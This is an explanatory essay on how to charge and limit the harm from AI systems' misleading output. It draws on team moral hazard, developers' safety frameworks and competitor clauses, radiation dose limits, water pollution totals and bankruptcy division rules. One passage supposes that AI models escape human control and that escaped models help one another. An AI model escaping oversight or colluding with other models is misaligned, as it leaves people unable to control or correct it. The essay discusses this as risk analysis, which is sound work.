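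### Why the bills can't just add up to the harm

It seems natural to fix the overcharging by making the three bills add up to the damage. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this would weaken the incentives. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the assumptions behind the theorem:

- The team has at least two members, and each chooses how much effort to make.
- Payments can depend only on the team's total output, because nobody can observe individual effort.
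- Output rises smoothly with effort, and extra effort becomes no more productive as a member works harder.
- Members care only about their pay and the cost of their own effort, which rises smoothly and at least as fast as the effort does.
- The best result for the team as a whole leaves a surplus after the cost of effort, and requires some effort from everyone.
- The members' payments always add up to exactly what the team produces.

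Under these assumptions, however the output is shared, at least one member would gain by departing from the best effort levels, so these levels are not an equilibrium.

To see why, suppose a team of three is working at the best levels, and one member slacks slightly, so output falls by £1. At the best levels, producing the last £1 of output costs about £1 of effort, so the slacker saves about £1. To deter this, their pay must fall by at least as much. But nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by £1. Total pay must therefore fall by £3, although the team has only £1 less to share.

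The same arithmetic applies to harm. At the target of 6 units, a little more misleading output adds harm at a rate of 1.2 per unit. To give every firm the full incentive to avoid it, each of the three bills must rise at that rate, for a total of 3.6 per unit. If the bills must total the harm, they can rise by only 1.2 per unit altogether, so firms bear on average a third of the harm they add, or a hundredth if there are 100 firms.

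A fair division of blame and an effective charge may therefore be different amounts. A court dividing 10 units of past damage has good reason to want shares that add up to 10. A regulator who wants less damage next year may do better to charge each firm 4.8, but should not tell C that this amount measures its guilt. C's managers could still complain that they are paying for their competitors' conduct. The charge is easier to defend if the firms get plenty of warning and a target they can realistically meet.

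One way around the theorem is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the team's total. In Border's example, every member gets a bonus if the team reaches its best total, and no one gets anything if it falls short. Someone outside the team then keeps whatever the members don't receive. Holmstrom sees this as one advantage of firms whose owners don't do all the work. With an ambient charge, the outsider is the government, which collects 14.4 units when firms fail and nothing when they succeed. Letting the regulator keep the money would be unwise.

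*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out that this solution doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. A small AI company probably would, because one bad reading could bankrupt it. The paper also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor. This contract can produce the best effort levels in more situations than any other budget-balanced contract, but few governments would want to justify it to the firms it punished.

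Better measurement could be a more acceptable solution. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several measurable dimensions. In general, payments can add up and still give the right incentives if the number of dimensions is greater than the total number of choices the members make, divided by one less than the number of members. For three firms that each make one choice, this threshold is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so two dimensions would be enough. A regulator could, for example, measure false medical claims and false election claims separately. If A's errors were mostly medical and B's mostly political, the pattern of damage would help to show who had been careless. This would work less well if the systems tended to make the same mistakes, which Kim, Garg and colleagues found accurate models often do.

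### Taxing poor content and regulating platforms

If the regulator could observe each firm's misleading output, it could instead charge each firm 1.2 per unit of its own output. A, B and C would then pay 6, 3.6 and 2.4. Each firm would still save 1.2 by cutting a unit, as under the ambient charge, but the charge would be fairer because each firm would pay only for its own output. C would pay half as much as before.

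*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a tax of this kind on low-quality content, along with obligations for platforms. Its model has a single platform, many content producers and many consumers. First, the platform decides how strictly to moderate and how much to promote each kind of content. Producers then use AI and skilled workers to make high-quality or low-quality content. Finally, consumers see an unreliable sign of the content's quality and decide whether checking it is worth the effort.

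Zhang and Zhang's central assumption is that AI easily replaces people in producing poor content but mainly assists them in producing good content. They set the *elasticity of substitution*, which is higher when producers can more easily swap one input for another, at 1.5 for poor content and 0.75 for good content. With their other starting figures, their cost formula implies that AI makes up about 88 percent of the cost of poor content and 27 percent of the cost of good content. A 1 percent fall in the price of AI therefore makes poor content about 0.88 percent cheaper and good content about 0.27 percent cheaper. They conclude that cheaper AI increases the supply of poor content and can leave society worse off.

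They identify three market failures and propose a remedy for each. Producers ignore the damage that poor content does to readers and to trust, so the government should tax it at a rate equal to the harm from one more unit. Consumers who check claims make information more reliable for everyone, but receive no reward for this and so check too little. Mandatory records of where content came from would make quality easier to judge. The platform earns money from attention, so it may promote too much poor content and remove too little. It should have a legal duty to consider the public's welfare as well as its profit:

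(1 − α) × profit + α × (benefit of good content − harm of poor content)

The regulator chooses α, which is 0 if the platform may consider only its profit and 1 if it must consider only the public.

The right tax rate would change as AI improved, so Zhang and Zhang propose adjusting it with an Information Pollution Index, a weighted sum of four components.

| Component | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
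| Pollution density | Poor content's share of everything users see |
| Loss of welfare | User complaints per view, with more weight for serious harms |
| Loss of trust | How much more often users leave after heavy exposure to poor content |
| Technological risk | How much worse detectors perform on the newest models' output |

The tax rises when the index is above its target and falls when it is below, so a regulator could find a workable rate by trial and error without first knowing the harm function. But this works only if the index tracks harm, and there is little evidence that it would.

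Zhang and Zhang tested their ideas in simulations, one of which had 100 producers and 300 consumers, and acknowledge that they did not estimate the parameters from real data. The index had a correlation of −0.84 with social welfare, but a loss of welfare is one of its components, so some negative correlation is expected. In their theory, each component's weight depends on how much it affects welfare, but in the simulation they chose the weights themselves. With other weights, the correlation was weaker, between 0.49 and 0.71 in absolute value.

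The simulated tax was an increase in the platform's share of revenue, which producers of good content pay too. A joint policy produced the highest welfare, 2.3 percent above the baseline, but reduced poor content's share of attention only from 0.774 to 0.753. The tax alone reduced it to 0.663. These results don't show that combining policies is the best way to reduce information pollution, and none of the six scenarios clearly tests the platform's duty.

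The theory also has a gap. Zhang and Zhang prove that as AI gets cheaper, its share of costs rises for poor content and falls for good content, but they don't prove that the share was larger for poor content to begin with, so their claim about costs holds only if AI is cheap enough. Their assumption about good content may not last either. If AI learned to do the checking and research in addition to the writing, good content might become cheaper as quickly as poor content.

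The model also leaves out AI developers, which is a more serious omission for dividing responsibility. It treats AI only as something that producers rent. In the example of the false article about painkillers, the blogger would pay the tax, and it would affect the developer only if it drove away customers. Someone would also have to decide which articles were poor enough to tax. Zhang and Zhang recognise that this could lead to censorship. A government might be tempted to classify its critics' articles as poor so that it could tax them.

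The platform's duty is the most practical part of the proposal, because a platform can limit an article's spread without knowing which model wrote it. The platform would still have to judge the article's quality, but platforms already do this when they moderate and rank posts. The duty wouldn't cover the answers that chatbots give users in private.

A government could also require contributions that don't depend on anyone's share of the harm. Huang and Siddarth propose that AI companies jointly fund organisations to monitor and audit their models, and that they contribute high-quality data to the digital commons. A company could do both without anyone proving what its system had done. But if its contribution stayed the same however many errors its system made, the requirement would give the company no extra reason to reduce them.

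## Why does a limit on each system need an allocation rule?

A charge gives firms a reason to cut misleading output, but any firm can choose to pay it and carry on, so the total remains uncertain. A regulator that wanted more certainty could set a *per-system limit*, the most harm or harmful output permitted to one system. Inspectors would find such a limit convenient, because they could check one product without knowing anything about the others. But it doesn't limit the total:

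1. If each of N systems may emit up to L units, together they may emit N × L units.
2. A total limit of Q is therefore secure only if N × L is no greater than Q.
3. If L is fixed and anyone may launch a new system, N × L can pass Q without any system exceeding its limit.
4. To protect the total, the regulator has to cap the number of systems or lower L as the number rises.

An *allocation rule* turns a total limit, Q, into a limit for each system. The simplest rule gives each of the N systems an equal share, L = Q ÷ N. The limits can also differ, as long as they add up to no more than Q.

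Suppose that harm accelerates and the regulator wants no more than 6 units of misleading output in total, which would do 3.6 units of harm. It limits A, B and C to 2 units each. A has to cut 3 units and B has to cut 1, while C already complies. Then another company launches a fourth system, D, which also emits 2 units. Every system is within its limit, but total output is now 8 units and the harm is 6.4.

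| Systems emitting 2 units each | Total output | Harm (accelerating) | Limit per system that would keep the total at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.6 |

With five systems, the public is no better off than before the limit. The threshold case is worse, because D's arrival raises output from 6 units to 8 and harm from 0 to 10. In the saturating case, the limit doesn't help even with three systems.

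N × L is the maximum total output, and the actual total may be lower. D might win most of its users from A, B and C, so that total output hardly rises. But the limit was holding A well below the 5 units it used to emit, so if A lost some users to D, its owner could save money by checking answers less carefully until A was back at 2 units. A's owner could also sell the model as three products and emit up to 6 units. Even if the regulator counted those as one system, new owners could enter the market.

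### Error rates and growing use

A regulator might prefer to limit each system's error rate, which is easier to audit than its volume. The total number of errors then depends on how much each system is used as well as on the number of systems.

In the earlier invented figures, A, B and C produce 50, 15 and 5 million outputs, with error rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent. Suppose the regulator limits each system's error rate to 10 percent. A already complies, B halves its rate, and C cuts its rate by three-quarters. Misleading output falls from 10 units to 7, and harm in the accelerating case falls from 10 to 4.9. If use of all three systems then doubles, misleading output rises to 14 units and harm to 19.6. That is almost twice the harm there was before the limit, although no system has become less accurate. To keep misleading output at 7 units, the regulator would have to lower the limit to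 5 percent.

Chatbots have become more accurate, but a rise in the number of answers can easily cancel even a large improvement. A 38 percent rise would have offset the whole fall in the rate of problem answers that the EBU reported.

### Limits on added risk

AI developers' *safety frameworks*, their published policies on which dangerous abilities in a model would require stronger safeguards, have a similar weakness. Many developers assess *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds to a chosen baseline. This calculation resembles marginal contribution, but developers use it to decide whether a release is acceptable, whereas the earlier debate was about dividing blame for harm already done.

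Suppose a rule lets each release add 5 percent to the level of risk left by the last one. After n releases, the risk can be 1.05ⁿ times its original level, or about 2.65 times after twenty releases. The result depends on which level of risk the rule uses to calculate the 5 percent.

| Rule | After 1 release | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 5% of the current level | 1.05 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
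| Each release may add 5% of the original level | 1.05 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| The total may never exceed the original level by more than 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If six developers each released a model every four months, their 18 releases in a year could more than double the risk under the rule in the top row. A developer could also get around that rule by splitting a prohibited 10 percent increase in risk between two releases, with an intermediate version that added 5 percent and a final version that added the rest.

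The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the developers almost certainly know about it. The paper also describes problems with permanently fixing the baseline at, say, 2023. A developer that kept to the old standard while its rivals ignored it would fall behind, and the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

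*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes the choice in similar terms. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe alone while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. It recommends that they state it clearly and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high.

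Stating the baseline would help, but a pre-AI baseline doesn't solve the problem. Twenty developers could each compare their own model with the world of 2023 and correctly find that it added 5 percent to the risk. If those increases were additive, the total risk would have doubled, as in the middle row of the table. Only the rule in the bottom row limits the total, and it requires someone to decide who may use up the 5 percent.

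AI companies' practices differ even within one type of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind compares the danger of cyberattacks with the danger in a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do without specifying a comparison, and Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold.

### Which developers take competitors into account?

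Some developers go further and reserve the right to weaken their safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the other five as of October 2025.

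| Developer | Date of framework | How other developers' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It won't commit to its strictest recommendations unless rivals follow them too |
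| Meta | February 2025 | A model is a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It measures what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it rigorously confirms that the situation has changed, says publicly that it is making an adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising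 the framework, so the clause may not last.

Meta's test is a strict version of marginal contribution, and it has the same problem with overdetermination. If two models could each give an attacker everything needed for a catastrophe, the catastrophe would still happen if either one were removed. On a literal reading of the test, neither model is a critical risk. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

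Anthropic has changed its position the most. Under its May 2025 policy, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the risk. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans, which apply whatever its rivals do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations alone, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

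Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to lower its safeguards, whereas its strictest safeguards now depend on competitors from the start. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author who takes significant responsibility for the change writes that the company had always been free to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that the commitments were binding.

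### When would total risk stay the same?

The usual defence of relaxing safeguards is that it hardly changes the total. Williams and colleagues test this on different types of risk. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a rival's model already provides it. A second model that provides the same help adds nothing to the danger if three conditions hold:

- The terrorist knows about the rival's model.
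- Switching to it is easy.
- Using both models gives no advantage over using one.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist might use only the best-known chatbot and never discover that an obscure model would have been more helpful. Two models with different strengths can also do more damage together than either could alone.

If the conditions did hold, the danger would depend only on the most dangerous model available. Attackers would gain nothing by combining models, so twenty models that each stay within a limit would give them no more help than the limit allows for one. In this exception to the N × L argument, a limit on each system would bound the total without an allocation rule.

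Accidents are different because they usually add up. If one company's chatbot gives some users harmful health advice, and a second company drops its safeguards because the first has none, more people receive harmful advice. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about models escaping human control. Two models that each have a 1 percent chance of escaping nearly double the risk that at least one does, and twenty would raise it to 18 percent if the chances were independent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might help one another.

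A company that invokes a competitor clause also has to judge whether its rival's model is as capable as it seems and whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, although rivals keep some safeguards secret. In 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model before it had determined whether the model needed them. If a developer can't be sure about its own model, its judgement of a rival's model deserves little confidence, especially when a mistake would save the developer money.

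Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk gradually grows even though each company correctly judges its own increase to be small. They also fear a sudden race to the bottom, with the least responsible developer setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to partly guards against such a race. If two companies both made that promise, neither could lower its standards until the other did. But a third company that had promised nothing could lower its standards first, and the other two could then lower theirs to just above its level.

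Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. In their legal comparison, a worker has spent time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have caused the same cancer. Each owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

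Established risk management also gives reason to doubt a movable baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of the process and concludes that emerging practices in AI are often out of line with established frameworks, or may even undermine them. In the standard process, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk. A competitor clause lets it loosen them later, for reasons outside its control. The paper proposes no solutions and concentrates on what individual organisations can do, but limiting the total harm is a task for someone who can see all the organisations.

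### Why one developer can't lower the total alone

Anthropic had a serious reason for changing its policy. The total risk depends on many developers, so if a careful one paused while the others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

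The same thing could happen with misleading output. Suppose A's owner withdraws A, the most accurate of the three systems, and some of its users turn to C. A's error rate was 10 percent, so its 50 million outputs contained 5 million misleading items. C's error rate is 40 percent, so it would produce as many misleading items in only 12.5 million outputs. If more than a quarter of A's use moved to C, withdrawing A would therefore leave the public worse informed.

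Holding back alone also has drawbacks for the developer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap from a company that can't count on its rivals to hold back too, though Amodei says the wait may get longer. The postponement still had benefits that didn't depend on anyone else, such as giving staff time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's own systems.

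OpenAI makes a similar complaint, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that the company didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

This is a good argument for a common limit but a weaker one for relaxing safeguards, because a firm that can't lower the total alone may still be able to raise it. The developers largely accept the need for common rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should govern all the leading developers, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. OpenAI's leaders want shared standards that require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model passes a set level of capability, but they leave enforcement open.

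Even under common standards, the total expected damage can grow with the number of models. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that would be the same for every company, with a shared way of measuring them. This would make it harder for one company to undercut the others. But if the standard let each company's model add $1 billion a year in expected damage, ten models could add $10 billion, unless they were all enabling the same attacks.

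### From catastrophes to misleading answers

All these frameworks concern catastrophic risks, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the new model significantly increases the danger, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible way for it to happen, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The degradation of public information is large in scale, but it is usually gradual, and no single model makes a significant difference.

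Political persuasion comes closer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's current framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. But "manipulation" suggests a deliberate campaign, so the document might not cover millions of ordinary wrong answers.

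A competitor clause would be harder to defend for ordinary errors than for weapons, because a terrorist needs only one helpful model, while a wrong answer misleads only the people who read it. If C's owner relaxed its checks because A's were no better, and C then emitted 3 units instead of 2, harm would rise from 10 to 11 in the linear case and to 12.1 in the accelerating case. It would stay at 10 in the saturating case, where the owners of A and B could truthfully make the same excuse and all three could relax together. In the threshold case, C's extra unit would also do no further harm, but only because the collapse had already happened.

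The excuse would probably still sound more convincing for ordinary errors. A developer that weakens its protection against biological weapons has to explain why the extra danger is small, but hardly anyone would ask it to explain a slightly higher error rate in answers about history.

### How radiation protection handles several sources

Radiation regulators faced the N × L problem decades ago. Several nuclear plants, laboratories or waste sites can expose the same person, and each might be acceptable alone. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends a *dose limit* of 1 millisievert a year for each member of the public, and most countries follow its recommendations. The limit covers the combined dose from all regulated sources, but excludes medical treatment and the natural background, which gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

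The manager of one plant can't rely on this limit alone, because other sites may also be exposing the plant's neighbours. The Commission therefore pairs it with a *dose constraint*, a lower figure that applies to one source at the planning stage. For radioactive waste disposal, it recommends a constraint of no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year. British regulators use the same figure for new sources of radioactive discharges.

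Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts each would give a person 0.9, which is below the limit, but a fourth would raise the total to 1.2, which is above it. So the constraint also works only if N is small, which is a reasonable assumption for radiation. Doses usually fall with distance, so few people receive a large dose from several sites at once. Governments also license each site, so they know how many there are and can set a lower constraint where several are close together.

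AI systems have no such separation, because someone in any town can use A, B, C and D on the same morning. A regulator with a total limit of 6 units could copy the radiation figure and allow each system 30 percent of the limit, or 1.8 units. Three systems emitting that much would stay within the limit at 5.4 units, but four would exceed it at 7.2. The total could therefore still exceed the limit unless the regulator had the power to license new systems or to lower the constraint when they appeared.

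The dose limit also protects each person separately, so it doesn't limit the sum of everyone's doses. A million people could each receive a small, permissible dose. The Commission addresses this with a further principle that operators must keep the size of doses and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable. Most of the damage from a diffuse harm could consist of losses too small to breach any per-person limit, so a regulator would need something like this principle or a limit on the total.

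### How American water law divides a total

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 sets a total of this kind. It requires factories and sewage works to meet limits based on the available technology. Its drafters foresaw that a river might remain too dirty even if every pipe complied. For such waters, the law requires a *total maximum daily load* (TMDL), the most of a given pollutant that the water can receive and still meet its quality standard. The state or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then divides it:

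TMDL = sum of wasteload allocations + sum of load allocations + margin of safety

The wasteload allocations go to point sources, such as a factory's pipe. The load allocations cover everything else, including farm runoff and naturally occurring pollution. The margin of safety allows for uncertainty about how discharges affect the water. A planner can provide it by openly holding back part of the total or by making cautious assumptions. Many plans also reserve some capacity for future growth.

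A regulator could divide 6 units of misleading output in the same way. It might keep 0.6 as a margin of safety, since nobody knows the harm function exactly, and reserve 0.9 for systems that don't exist yet. That would leave 4.5 units for A, B and C. How to split those is a separate choice, but under any split, D's arrival wouldn't push the total above 6. D could have at most the 0.9 in reserve, and once that was used up, any other newcomer would need part of the existing firms' allowance. Similarly, under American water rules, a new discharger can't get a permit if it would add to a violation of the water standard, unless the plan has room for it.

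In practice, this law has been hard to apply. States and the EPA largely neglected it for about two decades, until environmental groups sued. In 2010, the EPA set its largest such plan, for Chesapeake Bay, which limits nitrogen from six states and Washington, DC, to 185.9 million pounds a year. The states missed their 2025 deadline for putting the necessary measures in place. Sewage works, which need permits, made large cuts, but runoff from farms has been much harder to reduce because federal permits don't cover most of it.

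A chatbot that runs on its owner's computers is like a sewage works because the owner controls what comes out. An open-weight model on thousands of private computers is more like farm runoff, as are people who spread rumours without AI. The regulator would have to estimate the output of such models and people and subtract it from the total before giving A, B and C anything. If C were an open-weight model that kept emitting 2 units, only 2.5 of the 4.5 units would remain for A and B, which now emit 8.

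## How could a total limit be divided among systems?

If three systems together emit 10 units of misleading output and a regulator wants to limit the total to 6, the regulator has to decide how to divide the cut of 4 among them. Economists call this a *claims problem*, in which several people have claims on something and there isn't enough to satisfy them all. The usual example is a bankrupt firm that owes its creditors more than it has. Serious formal study of these problems began with O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), published as a journal article in 1982. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the many rules that economists have studied since. Every rule gives each claimant between zero and their full claim, and the awards add up to exactly the amount available.

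In the running example, the claims are the present outputs of 5, 3 and 2 units. Suppose also that the yearly cost of cutting x units, in tens of thousands of dollars, is x² for A's owner, 2x² for B's and 4x² for C's, so a cut of any given size is cheapest at A.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to present output | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 9.44 |
| Equal awards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
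| Equal cuts | 3.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 12.44 |
| Talmud rule | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 10.75 |
| Least total cost | 2.71 | 1.86 | 1.43 | 9.14 |

*Proportional* division cuts every system's misleading output by 40 percent. According to *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985), the rationale for this rule in bankruptcy law is that every dollar of debt deserves the same treatment, whoever the creditor is. Here the rule treats every unit of misleading output alike, so the system that produces the most is still allowed the most.

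*Equal awards* treats systems alike, rather than units, by giving each system the same allowance unless it already emits less. C gains most because it doesn't have to change anything, while A has to make three-quarters of the cuts. The medieval scholar Maimonides adopted this rule for bankruptcy.

*Equal cuts* takes 1.33 units from each system, which is 27 percent of A's output but 67 percent of C's. If the regulator lowered the total to 4 units, C's allowance would be zero, and C could stay on the market only if it never misled anyone.

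### The Talmud's answer

The fourth rule comes from an old puzzle. The Talmud describes three creditors who claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate. If the estate is worth 100, they share it equally. If it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Scholars argued about these figures for about two thousand years, and one suggested a copying error.

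Aumann and Maschler found the connection in another passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person has in effect conceded half to the first, so they split only the disputed half equally, which gives the first person three-quarters and the second a quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division in which each pair of creditors splits its combined award by this rule. This division matches the Talmud's figures for the three creditors.

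It also gives A, B and C their 3.5, 1.5 and 1 units. Together, A and B receive 5 units. B claims only 3, so it concedes 2 to A, and they split the remaining 3 equally, which gives A 3.5 and B 1.5. The same check works for the other two pairs.

The same figures can be reached by increasing the total gradually from zero. The systems share each addition equally until C has half its claim. A and B then share equally until B has half its claim, and A alone receives more until it has half too. The total is then 5 units, and the allowances are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Beyond 5 units, the aim is to equalise losses, the gaps between claims and allowances, instead of the allowances themselves. A has the largest loss, so it gets the whole of the sixth unit.

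One argument for the rule here is that it gives the same answer whether a regulator divides permission to emit or the burden of cutting, since the regulator is doing both. This is a better argument than Aumann and Maschler's, which is that half is a psychological turning point. They suggest that creditors who get less than half of their money have written off the debt and are glad of whatever they get, while those who get more than half think about what they have lost. This is plausible for creditors, but it is harder to see why the public should care whether a chatbot has cut its errors by more or less than half.

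The limit can also be divided by averaging over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does for past harm. Under O'Neill's *random arrival* rule, each system in turn takes as much of its claim as remains, and its allowance is the average of what it takes over all six orders. A gets 3.17 units, B gets 1.67 and C gets 1.17. But if A took its 3.17 and left, and B and C divided the remaining 2.83 by the same rule, B would get 1.83 and C would get 1, so C would have a reason to object to A settling early. The other bankruptcy rules in the table avoid this problem.

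The *least total cost* rule shifts cuts to whichever system can make the next one most cheaply, until the next small cut would cost the same everywhere. It ignores fairness between firms. With outputs of 2.71, 1.86 and 1.43 units, that cost is 4.57 per unit for all three systems. To apply the rule, the regulator must know each firm's costs, and a firm can gain by exaggerating them. If C's owner persuaded the regulator that C's costs were 8x² instead of 4x², C's allowance would rise from 1.43 to 1.69 units.

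### What firms would do to get more

Proportional division rewards firms for having misled people in the past. Suppose C's owner hears that a limit is coming and lets C's output rise from 2 units to 4 before the regulator measures it. C's allowance then rises from 1.2 to 2, at the expense of A and B. The same increase gives C an allowance of 2 under equal cuts and the Talmud rule. Equal awards is the only one of these rules under which C gains nothing, because it would have received 2 anyway. Proportional division also penalizes firms that cut their output early. If A had voluntarily cut its output to 3 units the year before, its allowance would be 2.25 instead of 3.

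The usual remedy is to base claims on a period before anyone expected a limit. When the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, it based most allowances on the fuel each plant had burned from 1985 to 1987. A power station's fuel use changes slowly, but the use of a chatbot can change a lot in three years. Basing allowances on old figures would give them to products that hardly anyone still uses, and none to their replacements.

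Firms could also change how many systems they appear to have. For example, A's owner could sell the model as two products that emit 2.5 units each. *Bankruptcy Models* (York College, CUNY, 2016) raises the same issue about a creditor who pretends to be two people.

| Rule | Owner's allowance with one product | With two products |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | 3 |
| Equal awards | 2 | 3 |
| Equal cuts | 3.67 | 3 |
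| Talmud rule | 3.5 | 3 |

Under equal awards, a system can get a larger total share by splitting into several. Equal cuts instead favor merging, since B and C would get 3 units as a single system but only a total of 2.33 as separate ones. Under proportional division, neither splitting nor merging changes the total share, which is probably its biggest advantage.

A regulator would also want to be able to tighten the limit later without reopening the whole argument over how to divide it. Suppose the total falls from 6 units to 4. The regulator could divide the 4 units using the original claims of 5, 3 and 2, or treat the existing allowances as the new claims. Thomson says a rule satisfies *composition down* if it gives the same answer either way. Proportional division, equal awards and equal cuts all do. The Talmud rule does not. It gives A 1.5 units by the first method and 2.75 by the second,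 so A and B would have reason to dispute the method every time the limit changed.

### Is past output a claim at all?

Creditors in a bankruptcy are owed the money they claim, but A's owner isn't owed the right to mislead people 5 million times a year. Using past output as the claim treats existing pollution as something like property, an assumption that comes before the choice between proportional division and the Talmud rule.

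Governments have had the same argument about how to divide the *carbon budget* among countries. This budget is scientists' estimate of how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. The main proposals divide it according to past emissions, equal shares per person, or capacity to pay.

The result depends heavily on which of these one picks. In 2014, the climate scientist Michael Raupach and colleagues proposed a formula that mixes the first two:

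country's share = (1 − w) × its share of present emissions + w × its share of world population

The weight w is 0 for someone who cares only about present emissions and 1 for someone who cares only about population. With recent, approximate figures, the formula gives these shares of the remaining budget.

| Weight on population | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 13% |
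| 1 | 4% | 18% |

The US share falls by more than two-thirds from top to bottom, while India's more than doubles. Counting past emissions widens the gap. Countries have emitted roughly 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, about 430 billion of it from the United States. If the world could emit another 1,000 billion, and each country's past and future emissions had to match its share of population, the US would be entitled to about 110 billion tonnes in total. It passed that amount long ago, so its remaining share would be negative.

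In practice, governments have mostly started from past emissions and then bargained. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most rich countries' targets as percentage changes from their 1990 emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoids the division by letting each country choose its own target, so the targets don't add up to any agreed total. The EU does use capacity for sectors such as road transport and buildings. By 2030, Bulgaria must cut these emissions by 10 percent from their 2005 level, and Germany, Denmark and a few other rich members must cut theirs by 50 percent.

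For AI systems, the closest equivalent to equal shares per person is equal shares per answer. A, B and C give 50, 15 and 5 million answers, so dividing 6 units in proportion gives them 4.29, 1.29 and 0.43. This rewards systems for being accurate and useful to many people, rather than for having made many mistakes. A has to cut only 0.71 units, while C has to cut nearly four-fifths of its misleading output. With the invented costs, this is also the most expensive rule so far, at 16.27.

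But the number of answers is easy to inflate. If C split each reply into two messages, its count would double and its allowance would rise from 0.43 to 0.8. Counting users instead would favour an app that millions of people have installed but rarely open. It might be better to count the questions people asked, but companies hold those records, and someone would have to check that the people were real.

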